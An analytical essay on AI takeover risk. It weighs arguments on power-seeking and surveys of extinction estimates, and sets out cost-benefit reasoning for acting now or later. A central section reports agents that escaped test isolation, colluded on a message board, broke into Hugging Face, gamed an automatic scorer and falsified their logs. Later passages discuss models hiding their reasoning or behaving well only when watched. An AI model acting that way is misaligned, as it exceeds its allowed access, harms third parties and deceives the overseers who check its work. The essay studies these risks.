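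Thorstad also argues that Turner's theorems prove too little. They suggest that an agent would avoid being switched off, but it could do that without taking over the world. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving fewer others for it to interact with.

Counting options can also lead to strange conclusions. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more possible futures than the rest of the agent's world, so Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would go, developers have an easy substitute for an off switch. If they would not, because Dreamland's states are so similar, then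 counting states is not a good guide to whether an agent would resist being switched off.

A defender can drop the counting argument and return to the example of the theorem-prover, which has reason to avoid Dreamland because it cannot prove anything useful there. This preserves the original intuition but not the mathematical argument for it. It also assumes that the agent cares about results in the outside world and has no other values strong enough to restrain it.

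Thorstad's last objection is that the theorems describe versions of an agent whose rewards have been reshuffled among the possible states, while a real agent has the values its training gave it. Even if most reshuffled versions would resist shutdown, we can infer little about the real agent unless training is nearly as haphazard as the shuffling.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but says it may not predict much, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The claim predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This weakens the comparison with people, very few of whom have ever had a realistic chance of ruling the world. It also makes the good behaviour of today's systems, which have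 no such chance either, limited evidence about later ones.

The critics have shown that instrumental convergence alone does not make an AI takeover likely, but this does not establish that a takeover is unlikely. Carlsmith gives the steps in his argument probabilities well short of certainty, and the argument requires only some deployed systems to seek power. The likelihood of a takeover therefore depends on which goals training produces.

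### Whether present training could produce a safe superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give the most pessimistic answer. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so they want governments to halt its development.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that training selects for good scores, which many different internal goals can produce. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and so gave us a taste for sweet food and sex. Once we were clever enough, we invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. They expect a superintelligence's goals to diverge in the same way from what it was trained for, as soon as it has options it never had before. In their view, it would then have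 little use for people and many uses for the resources they live on, and developers could not correct the mistake afterwards because humanity would not survive it.

The argument gives good reason to expect some mismatch between what developers train for and what they get, as in the simple case of the agent that collected keys. It is much less convincing as proof that the mismatch must be fatal. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas developers can decide how to train a system, test it and retrain it. He still finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning somewhat sobering.

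In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei rejects the claim that disaster is inevitable and argues that the risk depends on how companies build and train their systems. He objects that pessimists imagine an AI system fixed on a single goal, whereas real models learn many humanlike patterns of behaviour from human writing, and developers can influence which ones dominate. He still takes the danger seriously because training is unpredictable and can produce strange results.

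Amodei runs a company that builds these systems, so he has an interest in believing that careful companies can build them safely. But his view is also more modest and easier to defend, since it does not require predicting the goals of a kind of system that nobody has built yet. It is less reassuring than it might appear, because if safety depends on how carefully companies work, it also depends on competition between them. In addition, the head of alignment science at Amodei's company says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

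The argument for urgency depends only on the premise that highly capable systems could escape human control, which Amodei also accepts. This premise is weaker than Yudkowsky and Soares's position, so the argument can hold even if they are wrong.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke their rules on a large enough scale for outsiders to study in detail how such agents behave. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, came out the same day.

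From 7 July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. Over the next few days about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of those took part. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

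The agents seemed to be trying to pass the test. The designers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a general way to fool the automatic scorer. They appear to have attacked Hugging Face because it hosts data from tests, which might have contained clues.

OpenAI's and METR's reports differ on what the agents hoped to find there. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check their methods and fail them for cheating, a check OpenAI had not set up.

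According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, read credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They gained administrator-level control over one group of connected machines. They also misused systems and accounts belonging to others, and broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. The security breach was serious, but it caused far less than the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's argument.

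Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it with the attack the next day. For a week, then, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done.

Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. METR found clear evidence that they succeeded in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, though only in small trials. When their reasoning mentioned a purpose, it was to fool the automatic scorer. Both reports found little or no sign that agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

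Other agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that might help the rest. One with a large budget left hesitated to end its run early for such an experiment, but gave in after others pressed it. It called the sacrifice "rational" and wrote that its own prospects were probably close to zero anyway.

METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI set the scope of the inquiry and could remove non-public information from the report. The transcripts were far too long for the investigators to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made several mistakes, and METR could not rule out that they had presented a misleading picture.

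The behaviour began before July. In May an agent in an OpenAI training run left a note asking other agents to upload a file that it needed but could not reach. By the end of that month agents had gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

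Anthropic also reported intrusions by its agents that summer. METR mentions improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents, and refers to a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on unsanctioned behaviour in the institute's own cyber tests.

### Early misalignment or careless testing

These events may be an early form of the misalignment Carlsmith describes, which would become more dangerous as models become more capable. Alternatively, they may be the result of careless testing, in which agents trained to get high scores did what they could to get them, in which case they reveal little about whether AI systems would ever try to take over.

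There is plenty of evidence that the test's set-up affected the agents' behaviour. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make agents over a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test.

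OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages from other agents, but none of these is especially rare. Companies advertise their agents' persistence and ability to work together, and ordinary tasks often turn out to be impossible because of a dead link or a missing file. An early incident in May began with a spreadsheet that referred to documents the agent could not open.

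A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs very many agents. It would cut 700 attackers to seven, but in July a single agent found both the first working Hugging Face logins and, the next day, the first way in. Hundreds of others joined after it shared what it had found.

The case for misalignment rests mostly on OpenAI's later review of training. Cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the research model. In one of those runs, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often, and shared information with one another in increasingly serious ways. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original and copied it, and the automatic check counted this as a success, which made similar behaviour more likely.

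Reward-seeking can therefore be seen as a form of misalignment, since training made OpenAI's agents more inclined to pass tests by breaking into other companies, which OpenAI did not intend. METR's reading of the transcripts indicates that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. This contradicts an earlier suggestion by Fortune (2026), in July, that they might not have considered what they were doing to be cheating. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The behaviour also did not depend on exceptional size, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

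The incident also illustrates instrumental convergence fairly well. Nobody had told the agents to acquire logins, internet access or allies, but all of these helped with the test, and the agents pursued them. In Thorstad's terms, this is evidence that some agents will pursue power that is useful for a goal. The incident provides much less evidence of catastrophic goal pursuit. The agents attacked Hugging Face for a test score, and one of their main coordinators seems to have lost interest in the attack when it turned up nothing useful. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some of the remaining agents noted that their logins had stopped working and decided to wait. Several gave up their own runs to help the others, which fits badly with any simple prediction that agents will try to survive.

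Careless testing probably allowed the agents to reach Hugging Face, and their training probably led them to try. The incident supports the premise that present methods do not reliably control AI systems. It provides little evidence about whether such failures could grow into the disempowerment of humanity, the step to which Carlsmith assigned a probability of 40 per cent.

Further observations could favour one reading over the other. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR's own inquiry in July and August did not cover these questions. The table lists possible answers.

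| Question | Would favour early misalignment | Would favour careless testing |
|---|---|---|
| When do agents break rules? | Often, even when an allowed method would work | Almost only when the task is impossible |
| Whom do they deceive? | People who could stop them | Only automatic scorers |
| What do they do once the task is over? | Keep access they no longer need, or try to regain it | Stop |
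| How much harm will they accept? | Serious harm for a small gain in score | Less and less as the harm grows |
| What happens after developers fix the training and the tests? | The behaviour returns in new forms in more capable models | It stays rare as models improve |

On the first two questions, the evidence from July leans towards careless testing. The last question is probably the most important, and it can be answered only with evidence from later models.

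Even then, good behaviour in tests would be hard to interpret. Carlsmith points out that a system with long-term goals might behave well as long as it risked being detected and corrected. The agents in July were easy to study because they wrote down what they were doing and why. If developers trained a model until such reasoning no longer appeared, they might have removed the tendency to cheat or only taught the model not to write about it. METR says that OpenAI tries to avoid training on this written reasoning, which helps keep it useful as evidence. Written reasoning would still not help developers detect an attack that a system could plan without writing anything down.

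## How likely a catastrophe is, and how much likelihood matters

There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, so every published probability of an AI catastrophe is a judgement, even one like Carlsmith's, which multiplies the probabilities of several steps. The fourth premise in the argument for urgency is that this probability and the size of the loss together justify burdensome action. The probability needed depends on how burdensome the action is and how much it would reduce the risk.

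### Published estimates

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 of them gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 but did not publish the answers until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises them.

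In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts spent several months exchanging arguments and forecasting disasters. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the tournament. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a separate survey from May and June 2026. That survey used two scenarios for 2030, a slow one in which AI is only a capable assistant to human workers and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

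International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain* quotes Hinton and Hubinger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, adds two higher estimates, one from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and one, reported second-hand, from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

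| Who | Event | Period | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | None given | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | None | Median 0.38% |
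| AI experts, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | None | Median 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Slow progress | Medians 0.08%, 1% and 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 | Rapid progress | Medians 1%, 5% and 10% |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None stated | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" |
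| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | None stated | Over 10% |
| Amodei | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | None given | None stated | 10–25% |
| Irving | Extinction | None given | None stated | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Few of these estimates can be compared directly. Amodei's figure could cover a disaster from which people recover, so it is not necessarily more pessimistic than Hubinger's. The question put to researchers has no end date and also counts disempowerment, so the same person could give a higher probability for it than for the outcome Hubinger estimated.

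The period an estimate covers matters just as much. If the annual risk is q, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − q)¹⁰, so a 10 per cent risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1.05 per cent a year. The expert panel's estimate of 10 per cent by 2100 is only about 0.14 per cent a year, and it is for a less severe event. The 70 per cent attributed to Williams is about 33 per cent a year.

Few people in the debate think the risk is spread evenly over time. Hubinger, for example, worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, not about present models. On a view like his, the annual risk might be close to zero for five years and about 2 per cent for the next five, which gives the same total. Reporters also change the periods of forecasts by accident. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has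 "this decade" where Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which makes his deadline about six years earlier.

A low threshold for "catastrophic" can produce alarming percentages. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years under business as usual. Losses of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, even if nobody died.

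The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will cause $100 billion in damage or kill at least 50 people by 2050 and, if one does, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16 per cent chance of at least one such event by 2031, which is hard to reconcile with a chance of more than 10 per cent for each of 18 separate risks. Part of the difference may be that slow harms such as unemployment can cost $100 billion without any single event.

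Superforecasters gave the same event a 70 per cent chance by 2050, which was higher than the experts' estimate. The superforecasters' low figures for extinction therefore do not come from a general belief that AI is safe.

Forecasts also contain unstated assumptions about what governments will do. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict the technology. If so, their low numbers are not a reason to leave it unrestricted. Williams's estimate avoids this ambiguity because it is conditional, and his unconditional figure could in principle be far lower if he expects regulation.

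### How much the surveys can tell us

The AI Impacts survey published in 2026 is large but does not represent everyone who works on AI. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. Frontier company staff are probably under-represented because their companies now publish less at these venues. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to reply, although most groups responded at similar rates in the 2023 survey.

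Self-selection can shift an average substantially. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending a Harvard event on the subject answered nearly the same question as the researchers, and their mean estimate before the event was 50.5 per cent. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may explain some of the gap. Interviews with insiders have the same problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a series in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an estimate of at least 10 per cent and called that number absurdly high. The series' organisers had approached people through their own contacts and admitted that safety staff were over-represented.

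Wording affects the answers too. The survey's respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation. Given a 56-year gap between their answers to two similar questions, respondents probably don't have a precise probability of extinction in mind either. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports critics' objection that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea of an existential threat.

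The median doubled between the last two surveys, from 5 to 10 per cent, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Many people answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in answers from 5 to 10 could double the median. The spread is more informative, with a quarter of respondents in the latest survey giving 1 per cent or less and another quarter giving 25 per cent or more. The median describes a typical respondent better than the mean, 18.3 per cent, which gives full weight to the very high answers. Someone who thought every respondent equally likely to be right would adopt the mean.

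Even a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent may worry more about something else. Portfolio mentions a study of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of respondents said AI's help in spreading false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In the same survey, 34 per cent were more optimistic about faster progress over the next five years and 34 per cent about slower progress.

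Language models give more uniform answers than researchers do. Kauk asked 241 models the AI Impacts question in November 2026, and the median was again 10 per cent, with nine-tenths of the models between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. More expensive models tended to give higher figures. These answers should not count as independent support, since the models have probably learned from published surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to polls, experts or forecasters.

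### A debate between concerned and sceptical forecasters

If people's estimates differed because they hadn't heard each other's arguments, discussion should bring the estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It recruited 22 people, half concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned participants were all AI experts, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over about eight weeks they read background material, debated and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds.

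At the end, the concerned group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other. The participants had also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers could narrow the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would, on average, close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

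The two groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group 40 per cent, that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such an outcome could happen.

The study had only 22 participants, too few to show how experts in general respond to debate, and it took place before agents broke into other companies' systems. But the participants had time, pay and access to the best arguments on both sides, and their estimates still differed by a factor of about 100. More discussion alone seems unlikely to produce a consensus that legislators can rely on.

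### Whether the numbers are unscientific

Hinton partly agrees with Hussein Abbass's complaint that such percentages are unscientific. International Business Times quotes Hinton telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess". He still offers 10 per cent, because he thinks people should be cautious when they don't know what will happen.

The objection is correct that skill at forecasting human extinction can't be measured. Forecasters show their skill by making many predictions and checking that the events they call 10 per cent likely happen about one time in ten, which nobody can do for extinction. Success on questions about next year is weak evidence of skill on questions about 2100. But humanity's survival so far is a poor reason to start the estimate from zero, as some critics go further and propose. Every species alive today has also survived so far,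 and advanced AI did not exist in any earlier century.

Officials have to make decisions about AI without a measured probability of catastrophe. Suppose a programme of safety research would be worth its cost if the risk were above one in a thousand. A minister who rejects it because the risk is too speculative makes the same decision as one who believes the risk is lower than that. Campaigners for a ban also rely on an implicit estimate, because their policy makes sense only if the risk is high enough to outweigh what people would lose from a ban.

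A decision alone does not show how likely the person making it thinks a catastrophe is. A minister who rejects a programme may accept that the risk is 5 per cent but doubt that the programme would work, or may know a better use for the money. It is more useful to ask how large a reduction in risk would make each proposal worthwhile.

### What a reduction in risk is worth

Economists value small risks of death with a figure called the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The figure describes how people trade money against risk, not the price of any particular person's life.

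Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies it to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

a person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when by his estimate the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

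The $100,000 is what it would be worth to remove the whole risk, and spending matters only by how far it lowers the risk. If p is the probability of death and f is the fraction of it that a measure removes, then

value per person = $10,000,000 × p × f

If the probability of catastrophe is 1 per cent, a measure that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $10,000 a person, and one that removed a thousandth would be worth $100. A measure that removed none of it would be worth nothing, however terrible the catastrophe, and one that handed the lead to a less careful developer could have a negative value. Jones accounts for effectiveness in a fuller model and still finds a case for spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year. But nobody has measured what fraction of the risk alignment research or any law would remove.

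The same method shows when the disagreement over p matters. The United States has about 340 million people, so at $10 million per life, preventing everyone's certain death would be worth $3.4 quadrillion. A $34 billion measure pays for itself if it lowers the risk by one in 100,000, and a $3.4 trillion measure does so if it lowers the risk by one in 1,000. The table compares these reductions with the two groups' final estimates, treating an existential catastrophe as the death of everyone now alive and ignoring when it would happen.

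| Cost of the measure | Reduction needed | Share of a 0.12% risk | Share of a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34 billion | 0.001 percentage points | 0.8% | 0.005% |
| $3.4 trillion | 0.1 percentage points | 83% | 0.5% |

The sceptics and the concerned group could both support the cheaper measure if they thought it would do even a little good. A sceptic could support the expensive one only if they thought it would remove most of the risk. Another commenter on Hanania's article claims that policy should be very similar whether the chance of extinction is 2 per cent or 17 per cent. That is probably right for research and monitoring, but much less so for measures that cost trillions.

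The calculation favours spending in two ways. First, it uses the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from how people respond to small risks and gives absurd results for large ones. At a 20 per cent risk, the formula implies that each person should pay $2 million, which most people will never have. Second, it ignores cheaper ways to save lives. If a charity could save a life for $5,000, then $34 billion would save 6.8 million people. To save as many lives in expectation among the 8.2 billion people alive, a safety programme would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.08 percentage points, some eighty times the reduction in the table.

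### Very small probabilities

Multiplying probabilities by losses can lead to bad decisions when the probability is tiny and the stakes are enormous. Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), which builds on an idea of Yudkowsky's, describes a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead offers the philosopher Blaise Pascal a large reward the next day in return for his wallet. When Pascal doubts him, the mugger raises the offer. If Pascal thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that the mugger is honest, and the mugger promises a quadrillion days of happy life, the expected gain is a thousand days. Giving up the wallet would still be foolish, though philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails.

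Some arguments about existential risk multiply a tiny change in probability by a huge number of lives. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom uses 10¹⁶ as a conservative estimate of the number of future human lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Advocates of almost any project with a conceivable connection to human survival could claim a benefit that large, so a government that followed this reasoning would be easy to exploit.

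The Pascal's mugging objection does not apply to somebody who puts the risk from AI at 5 or 10 per cent, because people routinely insure against less likely events. It applies better to the chance that one person's work prevents a catastrophe. If a researcher's whole career lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion, it would in expectation save about eight people now alive, but it would almost certainly achieve nothing. The objection is weaker against a government programme, which combines many such contributions and can have a noticeable effect. But it does apply if supporters can defend the programme only by multiplying a negligible effect by 10¹⁶ lives.

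### The value of the far future

Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) challenges the claim that lowering existential risk has astronomical value, without disputing that the risk is high. Suppose each century humanity survives has value v, and the risk of extinction in every century is r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth only as much as four centuries, because humanity would probably not last long.

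Now suppose people remove a fraction f of this century's risk and leave later risks unchanged. They raise the chance of surviving this century by fr. Surviving it is worth v/r, which includes the later centuries people can expect. The gain is

fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 1 per cent, and eliminating it is worth exactly one century. The size of the risk cancels out because a higher estimate means there is more danger to remove but also less future to save. A century of life for billions of people is a great deal, but it isn't astronomical.

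The result depends on the risk staying constant. If humanity faces a 20 per cent risk this century and only 0.1 per cent in each later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000v. Halving the present risk then adds 0.1 × 1,000v = 100v, the value of a hundred centuries. Philosophers call the view that risk is high now but will fall sharply the time of perils hypothesis. Some people who worry about AI find it natural, because a well-aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from every later danger. Thorstad thinks its defenders have not justified it. The hypothesis requires the risk to fall to a very low level and stay there for thousands of years, which is a much bolder forecast than the claim that AI is dangerous now.

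### Arguments that need only people now alive

Jones's calculation gives no weight to future generations and does not depend on extinction. If AI progress is rapid, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 5 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. That amounts to an average risk of death of at least 0.5 per cent. At $10 million per statistical life, eliminating that risk is worth $50,000 a person. If progress is slow, the figure is $10,000. Because the method values only avoided deaths, it puts no value on avoiding a future in which people are disempowered but live comfortably.

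The claim that extinction deserves special priority depends heavily on whether future generations count. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. For people now alive, the second war is only slightly worse than the first, because most of them die in both. It is far worse only if the loss of everyone who would have lived later also counts. Some philosophers deny that this loss counts, since people who never exist are not deprived of anything. They can still support strong measures against AI disasters, but they have less reason to rank an extinction risk far above a recoverable catastrophe of similar size.

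The weight given to future generations also affects how much delay is worth accepting. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, postponing it by a year would mean about 6 million more deaths, or 0.07 per cent of the people now alive. Someone who gives no weight to future people should accept that delay only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. Someone who gives them equal weight, and expects humanity to flourish for thousands of centuries, would accept it for a far smaller reduction.

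## Acting now or waiting for better evidence

A legislator could accept that advanced AI may soon endanger humanity and still vote to wait. Researchers learn more about AI systems every month, and a law written in two years could use what they learn. The fifth premise in the argument for urgency is that acting now achieves more than acting later. The size of the danger alone does not establish this.

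### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between acting now and waiting for better evidence the "evidence dilemma", a phrase that also appears in the previous edition (2025). AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The 2026 edition recommends no particular policy. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including some nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

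Compute thresholds show how an early rule can go wrong. Some current rules impose stricter duties on developers whose models took more than a certain amount of compute to train. This made sense while developers improved their models mainly through larger training runs. They have since found that a model also gives better answers when it uses more compute to answer a question, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold. Legislators would have written a better rule if they had waited for this discovery, but developers would not have had these duties in the meantime.

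The problem is older than AI. The British historian of science David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his summary: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a new technology is still taking shape, and its effects become visible only once people use it widely and build other things around it.

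Leaded petrol is an example of how waiting for better evidence can make action harder. American companies began selling it in 1923. By the time the evidence of harm was overwhelming, carmakers had designed engines for it and refiners had built their plants around it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Ignorance was only part of the problem. Public-health doctors had objected from the start, but the early evidence was too weak to prevail against an industry that wanted to sell the product.

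AI is already becoming hard to remove. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education. A fault in one model can affect every application built on it at once, and repairing the fault after deployment disrupts the organisations that rely on those applications.

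Collingridge advised preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. Biologists did something similar with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1974 leading researchers asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments. American officials issued strict guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the work proved safer than many had feared. Collingridge's advice is also a reason to avoid passing laws that nobody can amend or deploying AI systems that nobody can switch off.

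### A simple comparison

A short calculation shows what someone has to believe in order to prefer early action. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss if it is, and C the cost of a measure against it. Early action prevents a share a of the loss, and later action prevents a share b. Assume that people who wait pay C only if the danger proves real. The expected costs are then

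acting now: C + p(1 − a)L

waiting: pC + p(1 − b)L

Acting now is better when

p(a − b)L > (1 − p)C

The left side is the extra loss that early action prevents, and the right side is the expected cost of a measure that turns out to be unnecessary. If p is 0.05 and a − b is 0.2, the condition becomes 0.01L > 0.95C, so acting now is better than waiting if C is below about 1 per cent of L.

The table shows the most that early action could cost and still be worthwhile, with p held at 0.05 and the loss of all American lives together valued at $3.4 quadrillion.

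| Advantage of early action (a − b) | Highest worthwhile cost, as a share of L | If L is $3.4 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.05% | $36 trillion |
| 0.002 | 0.0105% | $360 billion |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Below 0 | Waiting is better even if early action is free | – |

A large L therefore doesn't justify acting early if early action achieves no more than late action. Someone who argues that governments must act immediately because extinction would be so terrible has shown that L is large, but not that a − b is positive. A large L also magnifies the expected harm of a bad law as much as the expected benefit of a good one, so a premature law that made later safeguards even slightly less effective would do enormous expected harm.

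The calculation assumes that people who wait will find out in time. Suppose a measure would prevent half the loss if people adopted it at any time before the danger arrived, so a is 0.5. If the chance of a clear warning in time is only 60 per cent, b falls to 0.3, which gives the advantage of 0.2 in the example.

It also assumes that the measure costs the same early and late. If entrenchment made it ten times as expensive later, waiting would cost 0.05 × 10C = 0.5C on average, and early action would be worthwhile if it cost up to about 2 per cent of L. If people learned to carry out the measure more cheaply, the threshold would fall only slightly. The later cost averages just one-twentieth of C in this example, so reducing it to zero would lower the threshold only to 1 per cent.

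### How much early action would gain

The main reason to think that acting now would do much more good than waiting is that some failures cannot be reversed, so a measure that arrives after them has no benefit. Smaller steps can be irreversible too. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

Long lead times also lower b, because they can use up the slack before a safeguard is in force. Chan and colleagues add that AI may speed up some threats more than the defences against them. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders both work mostly with software, so they could keep pace with each other. In biology, AI might help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to make, distribute and administer each dose of a vaccine. If AI progress accelerated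 sharply, ordinary policymaking would fall further behind, so Chan and colleagues want preparations in place beforehand.

The warning may also never come. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous capability could go undetected until after deployment.

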